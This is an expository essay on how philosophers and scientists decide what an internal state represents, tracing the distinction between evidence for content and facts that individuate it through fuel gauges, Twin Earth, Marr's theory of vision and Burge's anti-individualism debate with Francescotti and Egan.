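# How we tell what an internal state represents, and what makes it represent that

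## Two questions about what a state represents

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, and so can be correct or mistaken. Neuroscientists say that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge, and engineers say that a pattern of activity in an artificial neural network represents a cat. Each field uses the word somewhat differently. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared its uses in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and doubted that even they would all accept any single definition.

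The claim that a cell represents an edge raises two questions. The first is what evidence we have that the cell represents an edge and not, say, a shadow. The second is which facts make the cell's activity a representation of an edge at all. Philosophers of mind separated these questions most sharply in an argument over David Marr's theory of human vision, published in 1982. Marr used facts about the visible world to work out what visual states represent, and his readers disagreed over whether those facts also make the states represent what they do.

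### Vehicle, content and error

A car's fuel gauge illustrates most of what matters here without the complications of a mind. When the needle points to the halfway mark, the driver learns that the tank is half full. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical item that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, in this case that the tank is half full. The two have quite different properties, since the needle is white and swings through an arc, while the fuel isn't white and doesn't swing. A digital display could carry the same content with a different vehicle, and an identical needle on the temperature dial carries different content.

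The philosopher Fred Dretske used gauges to argue that representation requires very little of a system. His *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984) defines a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude, so tachometers and doorbells qualify. Dretske also split what a gauge represents into a topic (the tank) and a comment on it (half full), and used the word "content" only for the comment. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses "content" more broadly to cover both.

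Suppose the float in the tank sticks. The tank runs dry, the needle still points to the halfway mark, and the car stops on the motorway. The gauge has misrepresented the tank. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't misrepresent it. If a bad year leaves no ring and a forester gets the age wrong, the mistake is the forester's. Egan reports in *How to Think about Mental Content* that most philosophers who take representation seriously use the capacity for error to distinguish it from the mere information that tree rings carry. Error can also explain behaviour. Shea points out that if cells in a rat's hippocampus misrepresent where the rat is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. Yet a mistaken state can be physically just like a correct one, as when the stuck needle is in the same position it would be in if the tank were half full.

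Error also makes it hard to equate content with correlation. The needle's position correlates with the fuel level, but more tightly with the height of the float, and more tightly still with the current in the gauge's coil. When the float sticks, the needle is still right about the float and the current, so correlation alone doesn't explain why we call it wrong about the fuel. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same difficulty for neural networks, asking what makes a state represent a dog rather than a horse if dogs usually set it off but a horse in poor light does too. Baker and colleagues find the problem in the textbook case of the visual cortex, where a so-called edge detector could, on correlation alone, represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a patch of texture, and plausibly represents all of them at once. Something besides correlation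 has to narrow down what a state represents.

Research on neural networks often uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from well-known papers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote of weights that connect features, where the features are parts of the network, and also of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where they are parts of the dog. The post recommends asking separately what a network represents and which part of the network does the representing. It helps to use "feature" only for the vehicle inside the network, and to call something like the dog's head a property of the input.

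### How we can tell, and what makes it so

Shea distinguishes two senses of "determine", which correspond to two questions. The metaphysical question is what makes a representation have the content it does, and the epistemic question is how anyone can tell what that content is.

A mechanic can find out what a fuel gauge represents in an afternoon, by filling the tank and watching the needle or by tracing the wire back to the float. Dretske thought that the construction of such a simple device, and the laws that govern it, plainly reveal what it indicates. But the mechanic still hasn't explained what makes the needle's position represent the fuel level. On Dretske's definition, part of the answer is the gauge's function, or what it is for, and a person could use gauges for a lifetime without thinking about that.

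Scientists of the mind explain a great deal by appeal to representations, although, as Shea observes, nobody has an agreed account of what gives a representation its content. Without one, some disputes cannot be settled by data alone. Some researchers hold that mirror neurons represent other agents' goals, and others that they represent only patterns of action. Some hold that infants represent what other people believe, and others that infants merely keep track of behaviour. Researchers may agree on what the neurons or the infants respond to and still disagree about content. The missing account is what philosophers call a theory of content, a general explanation of which facts determine what a state represents.

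Geology offers an uncontroversial example of how the evidence for what something is can differ from the facts that make it so. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, notes that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins, not their micro-structure. Igneous rock has solidified from a melt, while sedimentary rock has built up from deposited material. A geologist in the field almost never sees either process, so she looks at texture. Interlocking crystals suggest slow cooling, and rounded grains cemented in layers suggest an old riverbed or beach. Texture is her evidence of the rock's origin, which is what makes it igneous or sedimentary. If settled grains somehow formed a lump with exactly the texture of granite, it would not be igneous, though every geologist who handled it would say it was. Obsidian, a volcanic glass, is igneous even though it has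 hardly any crystals, because it solidified from a melt. Biologists reason similarly about ancestry. On Egan's account, they would count animals exactly like pterodactyls, but with a different ancestry, as a new species.

In philosophy, a fact individuates a thing if it makes it the kind of thing it is, so that without that fact it would be a different kind of thing. Rocks are individuated by their origin, which lies in the past, though the evidence for it is inside the rock. For visual states, philosophers raised the opposite possibility, that facts outside the perceiver were only evidence. So we can't distinguish evidence from individuating facts just by asking which are internal. In *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, Francescotti (1991) distinguishes whether a theory appeals to a fact in trying to describe an entity from whether it makes the entity's type depend on that fact. A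 theory that does the first may or may not do the second.

### The variation test

A thought experiment helps distinguish the two roles. We imagine that some fact outside the system is different while the system's internal state stays the same. If the state's content would change, the fact individuates that content, meaning it is part of what makes the state represent one thing rather than another. If only an investigator's reason for attributing the content would change, the fact is evidence.

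The fuel gauge has a small picture of a petrol pump beside it on the dashboard. If someone replaced the picture with an oil can and changed nothing else, a new driver would lose a good reason to think the needle represents the fuel level. The needle would still represent the fuel level, so the picture was only evidence of what it represents. Suppose instead that the factory had made the same instrument to measure the oil in the sump, and had wired it there from the start. With the needle in the same position and the same current in the coil, the gauge would now represent the sump as half full. If Dretske is right about gauges, this is because an instrument's function determines what it represents.

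The same fact can be evidence of what a state represents and also make it represent that. A mechanic who learns from the manufacturer what the gauge is for has excellent evidence of its content, and on Dretske's view the gauge has that content because of what it is for. Similarly, a geologist who watches lava harden on a volcano has evidence that the rock is igneous and is seeing the process that makes it igneous. So showing that scientists use a fact as evidence of content doesn't settle whether that fact also helps determine the content.

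The test has a serious limit, because it requires a verdict about the content in the varied case but cannot supply one. Suppose a farmer takes the fuel gauge out of a scrapped car and wires it to the oil sump of a tractor, and the needle points to half. Someone who ties content to the purpose for which the factory made the gauge will say that it misrepresents the car's fuel tank, while someone who ties content to present use will say that it represents the tractor's oil. Each will run the test and find their own view confirmed. This does not happen with rocks, because geologists have already settled how to classify them, whereas nobody has settled how to classify representations. Applying the test still requires each side to specify the varied case and what it takes the content to be there, and it stops either side from resting its argument on facts that both accept. The tractor also shows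 that "vary" needs care, because a gauge that someone moves to a new place has a different history from one that was always there, and a theory of content may treat the two differently.

### Twin Earth

Philosophers applied this kind of reasoning to human language and thought before they applied it to vision. In the best-known example, from *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H2O but something with another chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The story is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell the difference. A speaker on Earth has a twin there who is identical molecule for molecule. (Strictly, this is impossible because brains are largely water. Egan remarks that this problem is ignored in the literature. The example would work as well with gold.) Both say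 "water", but the Earth speaker's word refers to H2O and the twin's to XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not settle what the speaker's words mean.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts, and from chemical differences to social ones. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who fears that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and whose doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then keeps the patient's entire physical history the same, including his pains and the sounds of the words he has heard and spoken, and changes only the surrounding community, where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh and dictionaries define it that way. In that community, Burge argues, the patient has thoughts about some other, wider ailment and none about arthritis. This variation test has very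 strict controls, but it also has the limit just described, since the last step is, in Burge's phrase, "an interpretation of the counterfactual case", and a critic can reject that interpretation.

Philosophers state what is at issue in these stories using the terms supervenience, individualism, and wide and narrow content. Facts of one sort supervene on facts of another sort when there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. If Putnam and Burge are right, the contents of thoughts do not supervene on the physical state of the thinker. Individualism is the view that psychological states do supervene on the individual's physical state, so physically identical individuals must be in the same psychological states, whatever their surroundings. Wide content depends partly on the environment or on history, while narrow content is common to all physical duplicates.

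Jerry Fodor defended individualism after Twin Earth on the grounds that sciences classify things by their causal powers, and a distant liquid that leaves a person's brain untouched cannot change what that brain will cause. His comparison, which Egan discusses at length, is a mock physics in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle while a certain coin lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the coin over would change the kind of every particle, but the change would be irrelevant to physics. Egan seems right that the trouble with H-particles is that they explain nothing, and that classifying things by outside relations is otherwise respectable, as the rocks and the species show. Such classification doesn't require the liquid to reach into the head by some strange route, any more than it requires a rock's origin to act on the rock today. "Causation is local,"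 Burge wrote, while allowing that individuation may draw on facts about the environment.

Philosophers dispute whether there is any narrow content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* records. Brian Loar gave one of the more persuasive reasons to believe in it, which Egan retells. Someone finds a diary that comes either from Earth or from Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The reader understands why the diarist stayed ashore without knowing which liquid was rough. So there seems to be a way of conceiving things that both twins share and that explains what both of them do. It is harder to state what that way of conceiving things is, because the word "water" in the statement already refers to one planet's liquid. Loar granted this, but held that psychologists can pick out such states in context without being able to state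 their contents directly.

The Twin Earth stories show, at most, that contents are wide. To conclude that the twins are in different psychological states, and so deny individualism, one must also assume that a state has its content essentially, so that with different content it would be a different type of state. Egan points out that a property is essential only relative to some way of classifying, and she gives the example of two physically identical answering machines. One, made for the singles market, answers callers with "I love you". The other, sold to the Isle of View Hotel, answers with the hotel's name, which sounds the same. A linguist who counts two different messages and an engineer who counts two machines of the same type are both correct.

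Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, reserves "individualism" for a view about how to classify states, and uses "internalism" and "externalism" for the views that contents are narrow or wide. She argues that computational theories of perception are both individualist and externalist, because they assign wide contents to states but classify the states by formal properties that physical duplicates share. On this view, a change of surroundings could change what a state represents without changing its computational type. Refuting individualism about vision therefore requires showing both that visual contents are wide and that the science of vision classifies visual states by those contents. Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory classifies them this way.

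## Marr's theory of vision and Burge's argument from it

Burge's claim about Marr concerns scientific practice, so it depends on how Marr worked out what visual states represent. He did this mostly in the technical parts of the theory, where he used optics and the ordinary behaviour of solid objects to decide what a pattern of brain activity could reliably indicate. *Vision* (Marr, 1982), published after his death, brought the whole theory together.

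### Three levels of description

Marr thought that we understand a machine that processes information only when we can describe it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which he called the computational theory, we say what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which items are rung up, or on whether the shopper pays for them in one pile or two. Marr took these expectations to define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be computing the wrong thing, even if it ran reliably.

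The middle level covers how the machine does this. It specifies a way of writing the numbers and a procedure, or algorithm, for combining them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Adding from the right-hand digits and carrying works for Arabic and binary numerals but not for Roman ones. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the transistors in the till, and two programmers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses.

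The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed one algorithm for combining the views of the two eyes in 1976 and a different one in 1979. Experiments on human vision counted against the 1976 algorithm and in favour of the 1979 one, but the computational theory behind both algorithms stayed the same.

Marr emphasized this top level most. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand the flight of birds by studying only feathers. For vision, the top level also includes the environment, because a visual system has to recover properties of the world from images. To explain how it can do this, Marr looked for constraints that are "generally true of the world". Burge and his critics agree that Marr used such facts but disagree about what he used them for.

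### From brightness to shape

Marr simplifies the retinal image to an array of brightness values, one for each point. Those values depend on the shape and position of the surfaces in view, how much light they reflect, the light that falls on them and where the viewer stands. The image combines the effects of all these factors, so a dark patch might be due to any of them, and the visual system has to separate them.

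Marr proposed that the visual system works in stages. The primal sketch describes the image, recording where the brightness changes sharply and how those changes line up or cluster. Its elements include edges, bars, blobs and the ends of lines. The 2½-D sketch describes the visible surfaces, giving the rough distance and tilt of each patch relative to the viewer. It is less than a solid model because it leaves out whatever the viewer can't see. The 3-D model describes an object's shape in coordinates fixed to the object, so a bucket gets the same description from above as from the side.

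Marr's idea of what human vision is for came largely from a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington. Some of her patients had damage to the left parietal lobe and could not name a bucket or say what it was for, but they could show that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that the main job of human vision is to provide information about the shape and spatial arrangement of objects, and that it can do this without identifying them.

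Marr credited the housefly with much less. A fly lands when the scene in front of it expands fast enough, and it steers towards small moving patches, using built-in settings that suit another fly a few inches away. Flies therefore sometimes chase falling leaves, but the wasted energy does them little harm. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that a fly has any explicit representation of the visual world around it, or any true conception of a surface. He was judging what the fly represents by what it does with its eyes in its usual surroundings, and Burge later argued that Marr reasons this way throughout his theory.

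### The filter and the zero-crossing

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, worked out the earliest stage in mathematical detail. Real images contain changes at many scales, from the hairs of a cat's coat to the soft edge of a shadow, and no single detector suits them all. Their solution was to blur the image by a chosen amount, which wipes out anything much finer, and then to look for places where the blurred brightness changes most steeply. A single filter does both jobs:

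∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here G is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve that does the blurring, σ is its width, and r is the distance from the filter's centre. ∇² is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions. To apply the filter, we centre it on each point of the image in turn, multiply the brightness of every nearby point by the filter's value there, and add up the results. The filter is negative within a distance of σ√2 from its centre and positive beyond that, fading towards zero far from the centre. The negative and positive parts balance exactly, so the output is zero where brightness is uniform.

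The first derivative measures how fast brightness changes from place to place, and it peaks where the change is steepest. The second derivative passes through zero at that peak and changes sign. A zero-crossing is a point where the filter's output changes sign, and it marks a sudden change in brightness.

The simplest case has only one dimension. Let the brightness be 0 everywhere to the left of x = 0 and 1 everywhere to the right, and apply the one-dimensional version of the filter, which is the second derivative of a one-dimensional Gaussian g(x). The output works out as −(x/σ²)g(x). With σ = 2 it has these values:

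| Position x | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0 | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.027 |

The output crosses zero exactly at the step. It peaks at about 0.06 two units into the dark side and reaches its minimum of about −0.06 two units into the bright side. The full two-dimensional filter gives the same values across a long straight edge.

Marr suggested that some cells in the retina and the next stage of the visual pathway carry the filter's positive values, while others carry the negative ones. A further cell that fires only when neighbours of both kinds are active would then signal a zero-crossing between them, so the brain would not have to detect the zero itself. In the terms used earlier, the activity of that further cell is the vehicle, and what it represents is still an open question.

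Suppose two sheets of paper lie side by side in even light, and the left sheet reflects 40 per cent of the light and the right sheet 80 per cent. A third sheet, lying elsewhere, reflects 80 per cent all over, but something blocks half the light from its left side. If the full light has a strength of 100, the brightness in the image jumps from 40 to 80 in both cases. The filter's output depends only on brightness, so it is also the same in both cases, at forty times the values in the table. A shadow and a surface boundary with the same brightness profile therefore put this stage of the visual system into the same state. Many real shadows have softer edges, but a sharp one is physically possible, and no amount of further filtering would distinguish it from the boundary.

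Marr avoided the word "edge" when he described the filter because the word suggests a real physical boundary. "We have no right to call these edges," he wrote of the zero-crossings, adding that anyone who claims the right must say why.

### What Marr took from the world

Marr based his own justification on facts about the things we see. He supposed that the visual system applies filters of several sizes to the same image, and there is no purely mathematical reason for their zero-crossings to agree. Marr and Hildreth found a physical reason. Brightness changes in an image because of a change in the light or in a surface's reflectance, distance or tilt, and each of these changes happens at a definite place. Apart from the occasional diffraction pattern, the visible world does not consist of ripples that spread out and add together. They called this the constraint of spatial localization. In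 the worked example, the step and its zero-crossing both stay at x = 0 whether σ is 2, 4 or 8, although the peak output shrinks from 0.060 to 0.015 to 0.004.

From this they derived a rule for combining the filters. Zero-crossings that have the same position and orientation in independent filters over a continuous range of sizes indicate a change with a single physical cause. If the zero-crossings differ between a large filter and a small one, either the large filter has averaged two neighbouring changes together, or two separate things are happening at different scales, as when a soft shadow falls across a sharp change of colour. A bright bar with its sides at −1 and 1 illustrates the averaging. A filter with σ = 0.5 puts the zero-crossings almost exactly at the sides of the bar, but a filter with σ = 4 puts them about four units from its centre.

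A picture of Abraham Lincoln made of coarse grey squares gives some evidence that human vision follows a rule like this. Most people see only the squares until they squint. Marr proposed that the large filters respond to the face all along, but the sides of the squares already account for the zero-crossings in those filters, so people don't see the face separately. When Harmon and Julesz removed the middle range of detail from the picture, the coarse and fine zero-crossings were no longer related, and people saw Lincoln behind a visible grid.

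The rule entitles a theorist to say that a single thing in the world caused the change in brightness, but not what kind of thing it was. The possible causes include a change in illumination and a change in a surface, so at this stage the mark could still be a shadow or a crack.

Marr used facts about solid objects in the same way to explain how the brain combines the views of the two eyes. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, known as disparity, is a clue to its distance. But the brain must first decide which mark in one image goes with which mark in the other. Four identical dots in each image allow sixteen pairings, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio relied on the facts that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and that matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are generally smooth. They turned these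 into rules for matching:

- Two marks can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both.
- Each mark matches no more than one mark in the other image, with rare exceptions.
- Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere.

Marr argued that these rules are enough to pick out the correct pairings, at least for a white surface with black dots on it. Suppose dots fill 2 per cent of the positions in each image. At the correct disparity every dot has a match, so matches fill 2 per cent of the positions. At a wrong disparity dots match only by chance, so matches fill 2 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.04 per cent. A patch of 10,000 positions would therefore contain 200 matches at the correct disparity and 4 at a wrong one. The argument works only if disparity stays fairly steady across such a patch, which it does when surfaces are smooth. In a snowstorm, where neighbouring flakes may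 be at very different distances, the same rules could easily give the wrong pairings.

The boldest use of the method concerns silhouettes. Any outline could come from endlessly many solid shapes, including absurd ones with spikes that happen to line up from where we stand. Yet when we look at the black figures in Picasso's *Rites of Spring*, we see quite particular solid bodies. Marr wanted to know what the visual system must be assuming, and he arrived at three restrictions. They concern what he called the contour generator, which is the line on the object's surface that projects to the outline in the image:

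1. Each point on the contour generator projects to a different point on the outline.
2. Nearby points on the outline come from nearby points on the contour generator.
3. The whole contour generator lies in a single plane.

Marr reported that a smooth surface meets these restrictions from every distant viewpoint in some plane if and only if it is a generalized cone. A generalized cone is the surface that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis, growing or shrinking smoothly but keeping its shape. A football is a generalized cone, and so, roughly, is an arm or a tree trunk. A horse's shape can be modeled with eight of them. Marr concluded that generalized cones must be important to the theory of vision, and he made them building blocks of the 3-D model.

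We tend to misjudge objects that break the restrictions. For example, when we look at a cube corner-on, the line that produces its outline doesn't lie in one plane, and the outline by itself looks like a flat hexagon. A hand shadow can look like a rabbit for much the same reason, even though the hands aren't shaped like one.

Marr's 3-D model has held up less well in later research than his general approach. Shimon Ullman, who worked with Marr, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision* that later studies challenged the central role of such models in recognising objects, and that computer vision came to rely on how objects look from particular viewpoints. This does little to weaken Burge's argument, which depends on how Marr reasoned from the world to the content of visual states. Marr's work on edges and stereo vision shows that reasoning just as clearly.

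### Burge's argument

Burge published the argument in 1986, in *Individualism and Psychology*. Egan sets out its seven steps, which in simpler words are these:

1. Marr's theory is intentional, meaning that it describes visual states as being about things.
2. The theory individuates its basic representations, and the information they carry, by the physical things or conditions that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
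3. So if those conditions had been regularly different, perhaps along with some physical laws, a person's visual states would have had different contents.
4. We can conceive of different conditions, and perhaps different laws of optics, that regularly produce exactly the same physical events in the person's eyes and nervous system.
5. In that case the person's visual states would have different contents, though the person's whole physical history might be the same.
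6. The theory individuates some perceptual states by their contents.
7. Therefore individualism is false of the theory of vision.

Up to step 5, the argument concerns only content and concludes that the contents of visual states are wide. Step 6 is needed because wide content alone doesn't refute individualism, as the example of the two answering machines showed. Burge thought the theory was clearly intentional, since Marr states its top level in terms of what we learn about the world through vision, and he regarded step 6 as unproblematic. So step 2 most needs support from the details of Marr's work.

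The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes Burge's position, which he calls anti-individualism, as a view about the natures of mental states. So step 2 would not be true just because Marr found the normal causes of visual states a helpful guide to what those states represent.

Burge illustrated the argument with an imagined woman who often sees thin, small shadows on the surfaces around her. When she does, her visual system goes into a certain state, V. Occasionally a crack of the same size reflects light in the same pattern, and her visual system goes into V then too. Burge says that V represents a shadow because shadows normally cause it, and that when a crack causes V, she mistakes the crack for a shadow.

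In another possible world there are no such shadows, perhaps because light behaves differently there, and cracks regularly produce the pattern that shadows produce in ours. A woman who has lived there all her life has a body exactly like the first woman's, with the same history of light striking her retinas and the same activity in her brain. She too is often in V, but cracks have always been the normal cause, so Burge concludes that in her case V represents a crack. When either woman faces a crack, she goes into V, but the woman in the other world perceives the crack correctly, while her double in our world mistakes it for a shadow.

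Part of this story is easy to believe, because a shadow and a crack with the same brightness profile would produce the same output from the filter. The story also requires the two women to match in every other physical respect for a lifetime, which is much harder to picture in a world with different optics. But step 4 requires only that we can conceive of such a match. The case also avoids the problem with the farmer's transplanted fuel gauge, because the second woman has always lived in a world where cracks are the normal cause of V. A critic can still reject the verdict. Gabriel Segal, for example, holds that V has the same content in both worlds, broad enough to cover both shadows and cracks.

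### From assigning content to individuating it

Marr worked out a visual state's content, or what it represents, by looking at what reliably causes the state in the world where people live. In step 2, Burge goes further and claims that those causes help make the state the kind of state it is. He therefore needs a reason for moving from how a theorist assigns content to what individuates the state.

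Burge's main reason comes from what Marr was trying to explain. Marr wanted to know how people see what is in front of them, and get it right most of the time, not just why certain cells fire when they do. Burge described the theory as "success-oriented", a reading that Francescotti discusses at length. Such a theory assumes that people have adapted to their environment well enough to get true information from it under normal conditions. It then has to identify which features of the environment their visual states represent and explain how the states come to represent them correctly.

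A scientist in the world of cracks might share Marr's aim of explaining successful perception. If she said that V represents shadows there, she would have to conclude that everyone is wrong whenever they are in V, and she would have no success to explain. It would be far more natural for her to say that V represents cracks, and to use the local optics to show why the retinal pattern is a reliable sign of a crack. On Burge's reading, she would be following Marr's own procedure in a different place, and it gives the same physical state a different content.

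Burge's argument about V has one advantage over his argument about the patient with arthritis. The verdict about the imagined community rested largely on how we would be inclined to report the patient's thoughts. Burge can say that his verdict about V follows from a method that a successful science already uses, so a critic who rejects the verdict needs another account of what Marr was doing.

Burge also drew support from the details of the theory. Marr used assumptions about the physical world to choose the elements of his descriptions. He did not count zero-crossings from a single filter as edges, because only agreement between filters ties them to a physical cause. He also rejected stereo matching based on raw grey levels, because a grey level has no definite place on a surface. More generally, he wrote that "the visual system tries to deal only with physical things". Some of the evidence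 counts against Burge, however, because Marr also calls the primal sketch a description of the image. The 2½-D sketch is a better example for Burge, since it represents distance and tilt, which are properties of surfaces in the world.

Burge then generalised the point from individuals to species. Suppose scientists found animals that get about successfully by detecting different visible properties from those we detect. Burge held that Marr's theory would attribute different types of representation to these animals, whether or not their physical mechanisms differed from ours. If he is right, the theory sorts visual states partly by what an animal reliably detects in its surroundings, not just by physical mechanism. Francescotti accepts that such facts guided what Marr said about content, but denies that they need to be part of what makes a visual state the type it is.

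## The reply that the environment is only evidence

Francescotti, a critic of Burge, accepts nearly everything Burge noticed about Marr's procedure. He identifies three ways in which Marr's theory refers to the world outside the head. It explains how people represent external things. It uses general facts about surfaces and light to explain why vision usually succeeds. And Marr decided what visual states represent partly by asking what people can reliably detect, and in what conditions. Burge thought that a theory like this individuates visual states by the perceiver's surroundings. Francescotti argues that someone who believed that content depends wholly on the brain could have reached the same theory in the same way.

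### Describing a state and classing it

The argument rests on two questions we can ask about any theory. Let Y be something the theory describes, and let X be some fact.

1. Does the theory appeal to X in trying to describe the nature of Y?
2. Does the theory make Y's type depend partly on X?

Burge needs to show that facts about a perceiver's environment help make a visual representation represent what it does. Francescotti thinks that Marr's practice supports only the claim that those facts are evidence of what it represents.

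He begins with a theorist who identifies every mental state with a brain state, which is about as individualist as a view can be. She may still ask which features of the world people detect, and she will notice that they see badly in some conditions, such as in total darkness or when someone is stimulating their visual cortex with electrodes. To explain how people see depth, she'll have to list the conditions in which they manage it, and her list may look just like Marr's constraints. None of this commits her to saying that a brain state becomes a different mental state when the lights go out.

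It is harder to say the same about Marr's reliance on what people can detect, because there the environment guides the attribution of content itself. So Francescotti imagines psychologists who are about to study some unfamiliar creatures that seem to get about successfully by sight. The psychologists already believe that the creatures' visual states have fairly definite contents, whatever any theory says about them, and that the inner properties of the brain completely determine those contents. They also believe that the best way to explain perception is to show how it helps an animal deal with its surroundings, so they adopt Marr's method.

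The team must first study those surroundings and find out whether the creatures can detect both horizontal and vertical edges, tell an object's edge from its shadow, and see depth. The answers affect what the team says about content. If the creatures behave as though the world looked flat, the team probably won't say that they represent generalized cones. If they are much better than we are at noticing changes in brightness, the team may posit more filters, of more kinds. If they see depth only when an object lies at a certain angle to their line of sight, the team will probably give a different account of depth from Marr's. Some of these facts will appear in the finished theory, since its purpose is to explain how the creatures use their eyes to cope with their surroundings.

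The psychologists still believe that the brain alone determines content. It is hard to find a contradiction in the story, though Francescotti expects Burge to call it incoherent. The psychologists use the environment as a good guide to content without taking content to consist in it, and a geologist uses texture in the same way. One coherent case is enough to show that Marr's method does not entail that content is wide. But the story doesn't support the psychologists' belief about the brain, because Francescotti stipulates that they hold it. They have no account of how a brain, considered by itself, would make one of its states represent an edge.

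### The perceiver who moves

Egan reached a similar conclusion by asking how a computational theory classifies the states it describes. Egan wrote in 1992 that knowledge of the environment is often "crucial for theory construction" without being part of the theory's "individuative apparatus". A theorist uses such knowledge to work out which problems the visual system has to solve, and to reject mechanisms that no animal is likely to have evolved. But on Egan's view, the theorist classifies the mechanism's states by their formal properties alone.

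One of Egan's examples is Shimon Ullman's work on how we see shape from movement. Ullman proposed that when the moving points in an image could belong to a single rigid object, the visual system interprets them that way. He proved that three different views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the object's three-dimensional structure. The proposal is sensible because most things around us are rigid. But the assumption of rigidity is part of the mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism will succeed if the assumption is true. An animal could have the same mechanism in a world where everything constantly changed shape. The mechanism would carry out the same operations but seldom recover the shape of anything, and Egan expects that such animals would not survive long.

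In her 1991 paper, Egan imagines a woman whose visual system is correctly described by Marr's theory, and who then moves to an environment where, on Burge's account, her visual states would have different contents. If those contents were part of the theory, a different theory would now be true of her. Egan finds this implausible, since Marr surely didn't intend his theory to be true of people only in their present environment. The woman's visual system still computes the same functions, by the same algorithms and with the same nerve cells. Only the description of those functions in terms of things outside her might change, and Egan regards such descriptions as a way of making the theory intelligible, not as part of it.

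The example is a little unfair to Burge. His second woman has lived among cracks all her life, and his later work ties content to the environment in which a visual system developed, so a recent arrival would keep her old contents and make mistakes. But Egan's point still holds if we replace the traveller with a physical duplicate who has always lived there, because the functions, algorithms and nerve cells are the same. As Egan acknowledges, this doesn't show that the theory ascribes no contents, since it might ascribe narrow ones, which would be the same in both places.

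Egan and Francescotti therefore use the idea that the environment is evidence differently. Francescotti wants to leave open whether visual contents are wide. Egan thinks they are wide, but denies that a computational theory classifies states by them. Shagrir says in *Content, Computation and Externalism* that most philosophers agree with her on this last point, but disagree about what else content does in cognitive science.

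### Why the computation works

Part of what Marr wanted from a theory would be false in the world of jelly. His top level covers both what a computation is and why it is the right one, and the explanation of why Ullman's mechanism works includes the claim that most things are rigid.

Kroustallis (2006), in *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision*, treats this division between "what" and "why" as the key to Marr's explanations. The "what" part describes the information processing. The "why" part contains the constraints, along with separate claims about whether they are necessary and whether they are sufficient, and these claims lead to a specific computation. On this reading, Marr's idea of inference is very close to deduction.

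Marr's account of stereo vision fits the description well. Morton, in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, calls it essentially a proof that if the images are detailed enough, any matching that obeys Marr's rules is the correct one. The premises are Marr's facts about surfaces. This is a claim of sufficiency, whereas a claim of necessity would be that the two images don't determine the matching without some such constraint.

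Kroustallis's reading is a bigger problem for Egan than for Francescotti. If facts about surfaces are premises in the theory's main argument, they are hard to treat as commentary that merely helps us understand the theory. But they could belong to the theory without individuating visual states. An engineer who proves that a bridge will stand needs premises about the river bed, yet an identical bridge on softer ground would be the same type of bridge, even though it would collapse. Kroustallis also allows that some arguments for giving the environment a determining role may fail.

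Marr's own words are unlikely to settle what his top level includes. Shagrir and Bechtel point out in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that he never gave a systematic account of it, and that philosophers have offered radically different ones.

### The argument from success

Burge has a stronger argument than the appeal to Marr's habits, and Francescotti states it for him. Information, like knowledge, seems to involve getting things right. A visual system can sometimes be wrong, but if it typically failed to detect horizontal edges, we could hardly say that it processed information about them. Marr assumes that the human visual system processes information about the world, so he must also assume that it is mostly right. Suppose that a physical duplicate of one of us lives in a world where having visual states with our contents would make him wrong most of the time. His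 states must therefore have different contents, so content does not depend on the brain alone.

Some invented numbers show how this works for V, the state that Burge says represents a shadow in our world and a crack in another. Suppose that in our world shadows cause V 95 times in a hundred and cracks cause it 5 times, while in the other world cracks cause it every time. The number of correct perceptions in each hundred then depends on what we take V to represent:

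| What V represents | Correct in our world | Correct in the world of cracks |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow | 95 | 0 |
| A crack | 5 | 100 |
| Either a shadow or a crack | 100 | 100 |

If V has to be mostly right, it can't represent a crack in our world or a shadow in the other. If crack and shadow are the only candidates, content is wide. But the broad content in the last row, which Segal favours, is mostly right in both worlds and is the same for both duplicates. The argument from success therefore needs a further reason to exclude broad content.

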